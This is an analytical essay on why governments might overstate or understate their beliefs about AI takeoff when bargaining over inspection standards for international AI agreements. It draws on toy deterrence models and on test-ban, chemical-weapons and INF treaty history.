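# How states may misstate their beliefs about AI takeoff when negotiating inspections, and what could make those beliefs credible

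## Why does a belief about AI takeoff matter to inspections?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and the term also covers how fast this happens. In the economic model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), takeoff starts when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field, and a country going at full speed takes 18 months to get from one to the other. Takeoff matters to diplomats because the first state to go through it might gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist or constrain that state.

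Several groups want states to agree on limits before that point. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a call for the United States and China to arrange a "verified slowdown". *AI 2040*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes such a deal as a scenario. In Gan's summary, the two governments agree in 2029 not to race, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a cap on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They make verification a key part of the agreement because the parties do not trust one another, and they concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

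*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) uses "verification" to mean any process that lets the parties judge whether the others are keeping an agreement. A state acting as Prover tries to show that it complies, and a state acting as Verifier weighs whatever evidence it can get. Under a mutual limit, each state does both. The evidence may come from satellites, spies, on-site inspectors, or features of the chips themselves.

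That evidence has to meet the agreement's detection standard, which is the probability and speed with which the agreement must be able to catch a given violation. Instruments alone cannot set this standard. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes adequate verification, meaning verification that the parties accept as good enough, as partly a political judgment. Daley points to the test-ban talks of 1963, when Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven.

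For AI, much of that judgment depends on what a state would gain from a successful violation. Patchy inspection is enough if secret training would yield only a slightly better commercial product. But if it would yield a decisive advantage, a state that misses one violation may not get a chance to respond. A government's view of takeoff therefore affects which inspections it will ask for or accept. Its held belief is what its decision-makers think, and its stated belief is what it tells other governments. A government overstates when it claims an AI lead is more likely to be decisive than it really believes, and understates when it claims a decisive lead is less likely than it believes. It may have a motive for either, since the detection standard determines how much access each side must give the other.

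### Speed, decisiveness and control

People who speak of "believing in takeoff" often conflate three beliefs about how fast takeoff will be, whether a lead would be decisive, and whether anyone could control the resulting system. An OpenAI paper on international security partly separates these by distinguishing uncertainty about the course of AI progress from uncertainty about its geopolitical impact.

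The speed of takeoff is connected to whether one actor gains a decisive advantage. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought a slow takeoff was more likely to leave many capable actors in play and so preserve something like the existing balance of power, because competitors would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepts a gradual takeoff but disputes that it is reassuring. Kokotajlo argues that a great power thirty years ahead of everyone else during the Industrial Revolution could have conquered the world. If the future resembles that period at ten to a hundred times the pace, the equivalent lead is between about four months and three years. A project could build this lead by using everything that others publish while keeping its own discoveries secret, provided that leaks and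 espionage do not speed up as much as research does. Kokotajlo puts the chance that one project gets into this position at 30 percent or more.

The argument is an analogy, as Kokotajlo says, and it is weakest on secrecy, since Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed. Still, it shows that a government can expect a slow takeoff and fear a decisive lead. The reverse combination is also possible. In Gan's calibrated example, a country six months behind advances in secret while the leader pauses for three years. It overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes takeoff first. Whether the temporary lead counts as decisive depends on what a state could do with it in the meantime, which has to be assumed in the model.

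Control is a different matter again. In *Part III* of a series on chips that can prove how their owners use them, Aarne and Petrie (2025) set out a small model in which two powers have an agreement and each considers breaking it. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1 and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. Cooperation is stable when

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1,

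where U(W) is the value of winning, P(doom) is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and P(W | D) is the chance that whoever defects first goes on to win. With a prize worth 1.5 and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the first defector needs odds of about 74 percent before defection pays. Raise the prize to 2 and 56 percent is enough. Raise the chance of catastrophe to a third as well, and the figure climbs back to about 75 percent. Belief in a large prize and belief in a large danger therefore pull in opposite directions, and a state that reports only one of them has told its rival little about how it will behave.

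The same two beliefs determine which game the states are playing. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that people who think verification must be nearly perfect are assuming a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side cheats whenever it can. According to the paper, a race to superintelligence is closer to a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if it is confident enough that the other will show restraint, and neither needs to be certain. This argument is persuasive for governments that expect to lose control of what they build, but a government that expects to stay in control and win still faces a prisoner's dilemma.

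Fear of losing control does not always help an agreement, however. When Gan uses the scenario's own risks in the model, with an 80 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start of the pause, the leader would rather stay paused than restart in response to a rival's breach. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring deters a breach until about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. A commenter on the AI Futures Project post described a case in which an agreement would depend on fear. If both governments knew a very efficient recipe for superintelligence, each could use it undetected, so the deal would hold only if each was frightened enough to refrain voluntarily.

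A state can be honest about one of these beliefs and misleading about another. It might sincerely say that superintelligent systems could escape human control, but not disclose its belief that a somewhat weaker, controllable system would let it dominate its rivals. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) treats belief in AI's risks and belief in its benefits separately, and expects governments that believe more strongly in the risks to be less concerned about sovereignty, much as fear of nuclear war led states to accept international inspectors. So a government that wants intrusive inspections for strategic reasons could get them by talking only about safety.

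### Early and reliable detection

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider how to detect training runs above an agreed size and undeclared data centres. They want warning signs that will very probably appear before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, similarly divide verification into checking the computing that a state declares and ruling out undeclared computing. A cheater will use whichever is monitored less well, so excellent monitoring of declared data centres adds little if a hidden one would go unnoticed.

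A belief about takeoff speed mainly affects how early inspections must detect a secret programme. In Gan's example, the follower needs 12 months of secret work to catch up with the paused leader if it starts when the pause does. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts a year in needs only 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. Inspections that take ten months to detect a secret programme would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

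Gan estimates how long an agreement between two equally capable countries could last, depending on how long a lead they think would be decisive. If a six-month lead is enough, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than either side gains from cooperating, so no agreement can start. If it takes nine months, an agreement can last nearly six months. If it takes twelve months, the agreement can last a little over a year, and if it takes eighteen, nearly two years. Gan stresses that the payoffs behind these estimates are illustrative, but in general a shorter decisive lead requires faster and more reliable detection.

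It is hard to say how reliably monitoring must catch violations. At the start of the pause in Gan's main example, a 32 percent chance of catching a violation in time is enough to deter it, because a violator that gets caught loses the large benefits of cooperation. Yet if a government cheated anyway, it would succeed 68 percent of the time. Someone who trusts the calculation will accept 32 percent, but someone who regards a single success as national ruin will not. By Gan's formula, holding the success rate to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country in the example would pay for. The lower standard depends on knowing how the rival values cheating, which is private information, meaning a fact relevant to the negotiation that only one side knows.

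Monitoring is useful even when it doesn't prevent violations. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) attributes much of the pressure to deploy early to each side's ignorance of how close the other is. A leader that could see its rival was years away could wait. But an agreement that only monitors leaves every party able to break it. Aarne and Petrie warn of "sudden unraveling", in which one party defects and all of them can immediately use their large stocks of unrestricted computing power for whatever the agreement had forbidden. The injured party has time to respond if a lead large enough to matter takes years to build, but if it takes weeks, that party may already have lost by the time it detects the violation. Daley says that inspectors who discover a model only after its makers have trained and copied it get information but no warning.

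An alternative is to use chips that block prohibited work. Aarne and Petrie think this would prevent a state from leaving the agreement overnight, but could fail in a worse way than monitoring alone. A state that bypassed the lock would race alone while its rivals' chips still restricted them. Under monitoring alone, they think quick detection could keep the first defector's odds of winning close to even, and the danger of a race might deter states from starting one. Which design is safer depends on how short a breach could be and still determine the outcome, so the disputed belief about takeoff affects the choice between locked chips and monitoring as well as the number of inspectors.

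### What inspection gives away

The access that shows a state is complying may also show where it is weak, as Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons also learns the layout of the base. Exposure cost is what a state loses when inspection reveals secrets that have nothing to do with compliance. Without it, states could ask for the highest standard of inspection available and stop arguing about takeoff.

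In their model, one state might arm and another might monitor it. A deal needs enough transparency that the chance of detecting cheating makes cheating unattractive. This minimum rises with how quickly secret arming would succeed and how much it would shift power. Security sets a maximum, because with too much transparency the monitoring state learns so much that it would rather attack, or arm itself, than keep the deal. A deal is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. A more decisive capability raises the minimum and lowers the maximum. It lowers the maximum because the inspected state would gain more by shutting out the inspectors and arming openly, so the monitoring state must concede more to keep it in the deal. Having conceded more, the monitoring state needs less of an advantage from inspection before it prefers to break the deal.

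It follows from Coe and Vaynman's argument that, without the exposure cost, states could always make a deal, even over a decisive capability that one of them could acquire quickly. The rival would arm just as fast without a deal, so a deal with good enough monitoring leaves the other side no worse off, and both save the cost of the race. On this account, decisiveness prevents agreement only when combined with the exposure cost.

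The idea has some historical support. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections of the 1990s because Saddam Hussein expected the United States to use them to overthrow his regime. By 1996, Iraq had in fact suspended the programmes the inspectors were looking for. Exposure may not be the only factor, since Vaynman argues in a later book that domestic upheaval plays a large part in whether rivals sign agreements and how closely they monitor each other. For AI, though, the exposure looks serious, because the same cluster of chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Daley notes that a monitor checking a training run could learn how fast a state can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Harack and colleagues call this trade-off the central political challenge for some of the agreements they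 study.

### A worked example

No published model seems to cover two governments bargaining over a detection standard while hiding their beliefs about takeoff. The numbers in the following example are invented for illustration.

Let q be the probability that a covert lead in AI would be decisive. Cheating that goes undetected is worth 100 if the lead is decisive and 5 if it is not, so on average it is worth

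V = 100q + 5(1 − q).

The 5 is there because a state can gain from cheating even if it doesn't win. The AI Futures Project estimated a less than 10 percent chance that a covert project in its scenario would both stay hidden and move fast enough to win, and concluded that the attempt would not be worthwhile. A reader replied that China would still benefit because the agreement would have slowed America down in the meantime.

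A state that cheats gains V if it goes undetected and loses 20 if it is caught. If p is the probability of detection, cheating brings (1 − p)V − 20p on average. Detection deters cheating when p reaches V/(V + 20), because the average gain is then zero.

| Probability that a covert lead is decisive (q) | Average value of undetected cheating (V) | Detection probability that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 6.9 | 26% |
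| 0.30 | 33.5 | 63% |
| 0.90 | 90.5 | 82% |

The required standard rises by 37 points as belief goes from 2 to 30 percent, but by only 19 more as belief goes from 30 to 90 percent. A dispute between a sceptic and a moderate therefore matters more to the inspectors than one between a moderate and a firm believer.

Now take two states, A and B, that both hold q = 0.3. They agree about AI entirely, and both can work out that 63 percent detection would deter cheating. They differ in exposure cost. Each values a mutual detection probability p at

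40p − (k/2)p²,

where the first term is the reassurance it gets from watching the other and the second is the cost of the other watching it. For A, whose data centres hold few unrelated secrets, k is 50. For B, whose military shares its clusters with civilian laboratories, k is 100. The value is highest at p = 40/k, so A's ideal standard is 0.8 and B's is 0.4.

Neither state can easily give its real reason for the inspection standard it prefers. A would have to say that it wants more inspection than deterrence requires because inspection hurts it less than it hurts B, and B would have to admit that it has a lot to hide. Either state would sound better making an argument about takeoff. By the deterrence formula, a standard of 0.8 is right for a state that believes q is about 0.79, and a standard of 0.4 is right for one that believes q is about 0.09. A therefore has a reason to overstate q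 and B has a reason to understate it, and an observer would see a deep disagreement about the future of AI that doesn't exist.

B has the stronger motive to misstate its belief. Moving from the honest standard of 63 percent to its own ideal raises B's payoff from about 5.4 to 8, while A would gain less than 1 by moving to its own ideal. B also has to misstate its belief by less than A does.

This argument assumes that reassurance grows steadily with p. If a state gained nothing from detection below the deterrent level and nothing more above it, both states would want exactly 63 percent, provided the exposure was worth bearing, and neither would have a motive to misstate its beliefs. Steady growth seems more realistic, because no government knows precisely how tempted its rival is to cheat, so a little more detection always adds a little more assurance. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar disagreement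 in the years between the world wars, when France insisted on inspections to be sure that Germany stayed militarily inferior, while Britain resisted them for fear of revealing its own weaknesses. They present both positions as sincere, and differing needs for assurance and secrecy were enough to produce the disagreement.

### The two meanings of "decisive"

Announcing that q is 0.79 can also work against A, because V in the formula is the reward for whichever state cheats, and A could cheat too. A is implying that cheating by B would ruin it, which supports a strict standard. But A is also implying that it would be strongly tempted to cheat itself, since it puts the reward at 80, while both states privately estimate 33.5. B may respond by demanding closer inspection of A in particular, or may wonder whether A intends to keep the agreement at all.

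Sceptics of arms control are quick to take a rival's claim that AI is decisive as a near-admission that it will not limit AI. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, derides the hope that hostile states will limit capabilities they deem critical to their political goals. Daley argues more narrowly that a leading state has little incentive to join a monitoring scheme if it expects its lead to become durable and decisive, because warning the other side weakens the advantage. If the leader in AI says that AI is decisive and then asks for inspections, its rival will want to know why it does not simply press on.

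Both the leading state and one that is behind may have a good reply. The state that is behind can say that its rival's secret programme would be decisive, while its own would at best draw level. It then admits to less incentive to defect, but the claim is believable only if the gap between the two states is large and visible. Either state can also say it doubts that anyone could control the system at the end of the race. In Aarne and Petrie's inequality, that doubt lowers the expected reward of defecting, however large the prize. But the listener would then have to accept a second belief, about control, on the word of a government whose stated belief about takeoff is already in question.

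## When does a state gain by overstating how decisive AI would be?

A government that calls AI decisive also tells its rivals how much it would gain by cheating, so it needs a good reason to exaggerate. It might want to get inspectors into a rival's facilities, slow down a state that is ahead, get compensation for its own restraint, or prevent an agreement while appearing to support one. These four motives are an inference from how inspection agreements work, and the cases that can test them come from nuclear, missile and chemical arms control. In those cases governments argued mostly about how much inspection was enough and seldom said how decisive cheating would be, so their demands for inspection are only indirect evidence of what they claimed to believe.

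### What a state could get by exaggerating

A state has reason to exaggerate to win access when it expects to learn more from its rival's data centres than the rival would learn from its own. State A in the earlier example had few secrets to lose. A state that trails in AI might be in a similar position, because its inspectors could pick up methods it lacks while its rival's inspectors would find little worth copying.

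A state that is behind may also exaggerate how decisive AI would be to persuade the leader to stop. This works only if the limit holds back the leader more than the state asking for it. In the nuclear test-ban talks of 1958 to 1963, a freeze had some appeal for the leader. Goodby, an official who worked on the talks, writes in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* that Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, supported a full ban partly because he thought the United States was ahead. A Soviet negotiator said Moscow had resumed testing in 1961 because of that lead. A follower therefore gains from a freeze only if it can keep catching up in ways the agreement allows. The state it wants to restrain also has to join. Kennedy hoped a test ban would hold back China's bomb, but China refused to sign and later tested in the atmosphere.

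A state can also exaggerate to get more compensation for restraint, since it can ask for more if the prize it gives up is decisive. Its rival must believe that the state could win the prize and would try to if it weren't paid. With the invented payoffs used earlier, a 63 percent chance of detection deters a state that values successful cheating at 33.5. If that state claims to value it at 80, it appears to gain about 17 by cheating despite those inspections, and it can ask for that much in compensation. But even a rival that believes the claim may prefer to spend its money on inspectors, raising the chance of detection to 80 percent and paying no compensation. The state therefore gains from this exaggeration only where more inspection is unavailable or would cost the rival more than the compensation.

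The test-ban talks included two attempts at such a trade, and both failed. Moscow wanted a non-aggression pact alongside the treaty but eventually signed the treaty without one. Kennedy offered Charles de Gaulle technical help with France's nuclear programme if France stopped testing in the atmosphere, and de Gaulle refused. His refusal suggests that he had not been overstating the importance of French tests to get better terms.

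A state that wants no agreement at all can insist on inspections that its rival will refuse. It gains from this only if others, such as allies, voters or neutral governments, would have punished it for openly refusing an agreement. Eisenhower told advisers in 1954 that accepting a pause in testing could put the Russians "on the spot". In 1962 Kennedy considered backing a British plan with fewer inspections than the American one. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official history, he was fairly sure that Moscow would reject it and thought the Soviets might as well take the blame. The Soviets did reject the British plan, although it was the milder of the two, so a demand need not be extreme to serve this purpose as long as it exceeds what the rival will accept.

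### Three inspections or seven

The test-ban talks stalled over underground explosions, which instruments could not always distinguish from earthquakes. The United States wanted to send inspectors to one in five of the doubtful events. Soviet scientists had put the number of unidentified events in their country at no more than 60 a year, and American scientists thought there were many more. The chief American negotiator explained that this meant 12 inspections if the Soviet scientists were right, and 20 at most (Dean, 1963, *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*). In late 1962 Dean lowered the request to between eight and ten, citing American research on detection. By February 1963 the United States was asking for seven, according to a chronology in Time. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports from declassified documents that Kennedy would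 have considered six or even five.

Moscow offered three inspections in 1960, withdrew the offer in 1961 and returned to two or three in December 1962. It did not justify its figure of three by counting earthquakes. Khrushchev then wrote that inspection was unnecessary and that he had agreed to a quota only for the sake of a treaty. Taken literally, this meant the right number was zero. A note to Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, quotes his reply.

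A rough calculation shows how much the disputed number of inspections mattered. Suppose that five of 60 unidentified events in a year were secret tests, and that inspectors chose which events to visit at random. Their chance of reaching at least one test would be 23 percent with three visits, 47 percent with seven, and 69 percent with twelve. Real inspectors would do better by going to the most suspicious events first, but they might also hold visits in reserve. Dean told the Soviets that three inspections a year really meant one, because Washington could never risk having none left.

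Whether 47 percent is enough depends on what secret tests would be worth, and American officials disagreed about that. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963) records McNamara telling a White House meeting that six inspections, or eight to ten, would be enough to rule out a significant test. The CIA director, John McCone, objected that the Soviets could spread a series of tests over several places, escape detection and learn something useful. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that only vigorous testing in every environment could keep the United States ahead. None of them needed to misstate their beliefs to reach these positions. Those who thought testing mattered more wanted either stricter inspection or no ban, and people with different beliefs about takeoff would divide in the same way today.

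Washington also seems to have wanted the access for its own sake. Burr and Montford write that the hope of opening up Soviet society strongly influenced American thinking on inspection, and they quote Eisenhower's 1959 wish for "qualified observers" there. Khrushchev's fear of spies was therefore reasonable. It was also self-interested, since he later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

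The case for an access motive is weaker under Kennedy. He offered to accept any reasonable Soviet precautions while inspectors travelled to a site, which a government hoping to look around on the way would not want to do. The number of inspections the United States asked for also fell as detection improved, whereas a state that wanted access would have looked for reasons to keep it high. By 1963 the United States was probably asking for one or two more inspections than it needed, as negotiators commonly do.

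Other pressures pushed the American number up. Republican senators had insisted on an ironclad system when Eisenhower's secretary of state was willing to settle for an imperfect one. Western governments also thought a treaty with weak controls would set a bad precedent for later ones, according to ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomatic history. Either concern could have led to a demand that an outsider might take for a bluff.

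### Exaggerating without lying

In *The Politics of Verification*, Gallagher follows the test-ban debates from Eisenhower to Clinton and finds that American assumptions about verification shaped the domestic debate in ways that made stable agreement harder. Daley draws on this history to explain how people can use real uncertainty for political ends. One example is decoupling, in which a state sets off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity that the surrounding rock shakes less and the seismic signal shrinks. This was physically possible, but how well it would work depended on the geology, whether the cavity could contain the blast, and what other traces the work would leave. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions that made cheating easiest and treated any remaining possibility of it as fatal, while supporters stressed how hard decoupling was and what a cheat would lose if caught.

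Forecasts of AI takeoff vary so widely that a government can misstate its beliefs by quoting real forecasts. If it wants strict inspections, it can present the fastest forecast that respectable researchers will defend as the basis for its planning. A government with the opposite aim can do the same with the slowest. If officials in both governments privately expect something in between, the first is overstating and the second is understating, but a critic who checked the quotations would find them accurate.

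Scientists are not reliable referees in such disputes. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth 1998) describes how Soviet and American scientists at the technical talks of the late 1950s split along national lines over what their instruments could do and how to read the data. Honest mistakes can also look like tactics. After the experts agreed on a monitoring network in 1958, the United States produced new data suggesting that they had badly underestimated how hard it was to tell nuclear tests from earthquakes. The data hardened the American position but turned out to be misleading.

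In other cases the political use is easier to see. In *The Politics of Verification* (an article with the same title as Gallagher's book), van der Vink and Paine conclude that people misused technical arguments to keep nuclear testing going during the American-Soviet talks of 1982 to 1990 on verifying two earlier test limits. Decoupling came up again in February 2026, when an American official accused China of using it to hide a test in 2020. The organisation that runs the global monitoring network said it had detected no such event. In *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control*, Batool (2026) argues that Washington can use the charge anyway, either to press China into talks or to make a return to American testing seem normal.

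Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to propose "killer amendments" that look like engineering requirements. A legislature or defence ministry may set such an impossible standard even when the head of government sincerely wants a deal, and the rival state sees only one national position.

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that inspection demands are a poor guide to how dangerous governments think a weapon is. It scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensively they verify compliance. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than agreements on low-risk ones, but there were large exceptions. The ban on biological weapons scored under 19, while a treaty that allows observation flights scored 36. Politics at the time of negotiation explained these outliers better than danger did. The researchers chose the weights behind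 the scores, but the biological weapons ban has no inspectorate, so it is hard to think of weights that would give it a high score.

### What happened when Moscow accepted

A government can test whether a rival's demand for strict inspection is sincere by agreeing to it. The rival should be glad to sign if it wants the inspections, but if it was counting on a refusal, it has to find a new objection or back down.

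The clearest example comes from the chemical weapons talks, where Vice-President George Bush presented a draft treaty in Geneva in 1984 that would have let inspectors go to any site at any time, with no right of refusal. Smithson writes in *Still Rudderless* that this shocked other governments, which then monitored arms agreements with satellites and spies. Moscow immediately dismissed the draft. In August 1987, however, it accepted mandatory inspections with no right of refusal, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists.

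The United States did not hold to its own proposal. In July 1991 it joined Britain, Australia and Japan in proposing a new draft on such inspections. The U.S. Army's *Chem Inspection* describes an allied position under which a state could delay inspectors and kept some right to refuse them entry. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a brief by opponents of the treaty, says the talks sped up once the United States dropped its demand for inspection "any time, anywhere". For several years, then, the strictest American demand had been an obstacle to a treaty the United States said it wanted.

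American conduct under the finished treaty suggests why. Smithson found that two years after it came into force, the United States had still not declared its relevant industrial plants. American officials wanted inspectors to tag only two munitions in each storage magazine, refused to let them weigh containers of chemical agent, and on one visit would neither lend them a plug adapter nor let them buy one. Yet the United States had insisted on X-raying Soviet railcars to check for missiles. Some American critics of the treaty wanted a new text that would exempt the United States from intrusive inspection.

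The missile talks ended in a similar but milder retreat. Washington had asked for inspections anywhere and at any time. Moscow accepted on-site inspection in 1987, after more than 30 years of American requests, but the treaty signed that December allowed it only at "specified locations" (FAS, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*). *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan 2019) reports 130 of these on the Soviet side and 31 on the American side, so the same rule exposed far more Soviet sites. A rule that opened every large data centre would likewise fall hardest on the country with the most of them.

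There are innocent explanations for both retreats. The missile treaty eliminated a whole class of weapons, so even one banned missile found after the deadline was a violation. A cap is harder to police because inspectors have to count. In the chemical talks, the parties were writing a treaty for well over a hundred countries, any of which might ask to enter an American site. American agencies and companies also had little reason to study how the 1984 proposal would affect them while Moscow was certain to refuse it, so they may have objected in good faith once it looked likely to be adopted.

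A retreat is weaker evidence of a bluff when sincere governments also retreat often. Suppose an observer thinks a demand is equally likely to be sincere or a bluff, and expects a bluffing government to back away four times in five once the other side accepts. If sincere governments back away only one time in five, a retreat raises the probability of a bluff to 80 percent. If second thoughts at home make them back away half the time, the probability rises only to 62 percent. These figures are invented, but the record of the chemical talks suggests that the second case is closer to the truth.

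Agreeing to a state's demand also cannot expose every kind of exaggeration. A state that overstated the danger to get into its rival's laboratories, or to slow the leader down, will sign because the deal gives it what it wanted. Agreement mainly exposes governments that wanted no deal or had not expected to be inspected themselves. It can also expose a government that wanted payment, if the rival accepts its estimate of the danger and agrees to the inspections that follow from it, but offers no money.

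The two sides must also agree on what the demand was. In December 1962 Khrushchev believed he was accepting an American offer. Soviet officials thought Dean had mentioned two to four inspections in private conversations, held without an interpreter, but Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. A Soviet official later told Norman Cousins, an American editor carrying messages for the Vatican, that the leadership felt "hoodwinked", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*. The American refusal looked like a failed bluff to Moscow, while Washington saw it as correcting a mistake. A written demand that specified a number would have been a much better test.

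### When reciprocity restrains exaggeration

Arms-control agreements usually give each side the same rights, which should discourage a state from asking for more inspection than it needs, but only if it has something to hide. In the test-ban talks, Kennedy offered Moscow the same right to inspect suspicious events in the United States. He probably gave up little by doing so, since Soviet inspectors would have learned less in an open country than Americans would have learned in a closed one. Reciprocity therefore did little to limit the number of inspections the United States demanded. It mattered far more in the chemical weapons talks, where foreign inspectors could have entered military bases and private companies.

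In AI, reciprocity would therefore restrain state B in the earlier example far more than state A. It would also do little to restrain a state that expects to keep its most important work off the list of sites, because the inspections it demands would expose only what it chose to declare.

### What exaggeration costs

The most direct drawback of overstating is stricter inspection at home. A government that has argued for 80 percent detection cannot easily say that 63 percent is enough when inspectors arrive at its own sites. Hosting inspectors takes preparation even when a government wants the treaty. To handle the missile inspections, the United States created a new agency that was first estimated to need up to 400 staff and more than $120 million a year. One of its three deputy directors was responsible for counterintelligence. Soviet inspectors gained the right to live beside a former rocket-motor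 plant in Utah and watch its gates around the clock.

Exaggeration may also encourage the programme it is meant to stop. Suppose a government's warnings raise its rival's estimate of the chance that a covert lead would be decisive from 30 to 50 percent. With the payoffs used earlier, the value the rival places on undetected cheating rises from 33.5 to 52.5, and the chance of detection needed to deter it rises from 63 to 72 percent. The government that exaggerated now needs some of the extra inspection it had only pretended to need. If the talks fail, it faces a rival with more reason to race. Inspections won by exaggerating can have a similar effect if they show the rival that it is behind. Goodby thinks that after the American spy flights of 1960 revealed Soviet military weakness, Khrushchev felt compelled to respond and made nuclear weapons a key part of his policy.

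A high demand is also hard to lower. Goodby agrees with Kennedy's judgement that the Senate, which had recently heard the government ask for twenty inspections, would never have approved a full test ban with only two or three. Lowering the number also weakened Washington's position abroad. In March 1963 The Harvard Crimson argued that by asking for seven, Washington had tacitly admitted that a treaty needed only a minimal number. A government that has told its legislature that AI will be decisive within months of a breach would find it just as hard to defend a compromise, even one its own experts had always considered safe.

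In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer of two or three inspections, and the treaty signed that August left underground testing legal. McNamara had argued that having no test ban would be riskier for the United States than having one that somebody might evade. If he was right, the agreement Washington lost was worth more than the last few inspections it held out for, whether or not its demand for them was sincere.

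## When does a state gain by understating how decisive AI would be?

A government may play AI down to get light inspection of a programme it is hiding, to keep a rival from racing, to avoid an attack on its own programme, or to avoid admitting that it is behind. These motives, like those for exaggeration, are an inference from how states bargain. The historical evidence is more direct. Stalin and Mao both said publicly that the atomic bomb would not decide wars, and both went on to acquire it.

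### What a state gains by playing AI down

State B in the earlier example understated its belief to protect secrets unrelated to AI, and had no plan to cheat. A state with a secret programme has more to gain. If inspections have a 63 percent chance of detecting cheating, a state that values success at 33.5 gains nothing on average by cheating. If that state persuades its rival to accept inspections with only a 40 percent chance of detection, its average gain from cheating rises to about 12.

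A state may be able to get lighter inspections by understating how decisive it thinks AI would be, even if its rival is privately convinced that AI is decisive. Deterring a state from cheating depends on what that state expects to gain, so a government that seems to expect little from AI seems to need little watching. A rival that thinks a single successful violation would be ruinous should be harder to persuade, because that government might change its mind about AI after the inspectors' powers were fixed.

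The leader has the most reason to keep a rival from racing, because its advantage lasts longer if the follower treats AI as one profitable industry among several. The leader benefits from this even if nobody is negotiating an agreement.

If a state that is behind in AI agrees that AI will be decisive, it admits that it will soon be at the leader's mercy, and the leader can demand concessions now. By denying that AI will be decisive, the state can resist those demands without having to deny that it is behind.

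A government may play down a technology because it is hiding a programme or because it is afraid of looking weak. Its claims about its own progress are a clue to which motive it has, since a government hiding a programme wants others to think it is doing little, while one afraid of looking weak wants them to think it is doing well.

### Stalin on the atomic bomb

In September 1946 Alexander Werth, the Sunday Times correspondent in Moscow, sent Stalin written questions, including whether the American monopoly of the atomic bomb was among the main threats to peace. Soviet newspapers printed the answers on 24 September, and the American chargé in Moscow cabled a translation home (Durbrow (1946), in *The Chargé in the Soviet Union (Durbrow) to the Secretary of State*). Stalin replied that he did not think the bomb as serious a force as some politicians did. He said such bombs were meant to frighten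 people with weak nerves and "cannot determine the outcome of war". A second English version, Stalin (1946), in *Answers to the Questions Posed by A. Werth*, has the same meaning. In both versions, Stalin conceded that the monopoly created a threat, but said that it could not last long and that the use of the bomb would be prohibited.

Stalin's own atomic project was small during the war, but by the time of the Werth interview it had been a crash programme for a year. Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* dates the crash effort to a decree that Stalin signed on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. In January 1946 Stalin told the project's lead scientist to work quickly, "on a Russian scale", and not to look for cheap ways to do it (Kurchatov (1946), in *Notes on the discussion between I.V. Kurchatov*). Three months before the Werth interview, a secret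 resolution of the USSR Council of Ministers (1946) approved plans for the bureau that was designing the bomb. The first test took place on 29 August 1949, twenty months behind schedule. According to official figures, more than 600,000 people were working on the project in 1951, many of them mining uranium (Holloway, in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview*, 2018).

Stalin plainly thought the bomb was important, but he may not have thought it decisive. In November 1945 he told the Polish communist leader in private that armies, not atomic bombs, decided wars (Gomulka (1945), in *Gomulka's Memorandum of a Conversation with Stalin*). He had reason to steady a nervous ally, so the remark doesn't prove what he believed. But military planners on both sides held similar views. In May 1949, according to Holloway, an American committee concluded that dropping atomic bombs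 on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the country.

His claim about the outcome of wars was therefore probably sincere, and it was reasonable given the small arsenals of the time. But his suggestion that the bomb was not very serious was misleading. A government could mislead others about AI in the same way by truthfully saying that today's systems would not win a war, while spending heavily because it expects later systems to win one.

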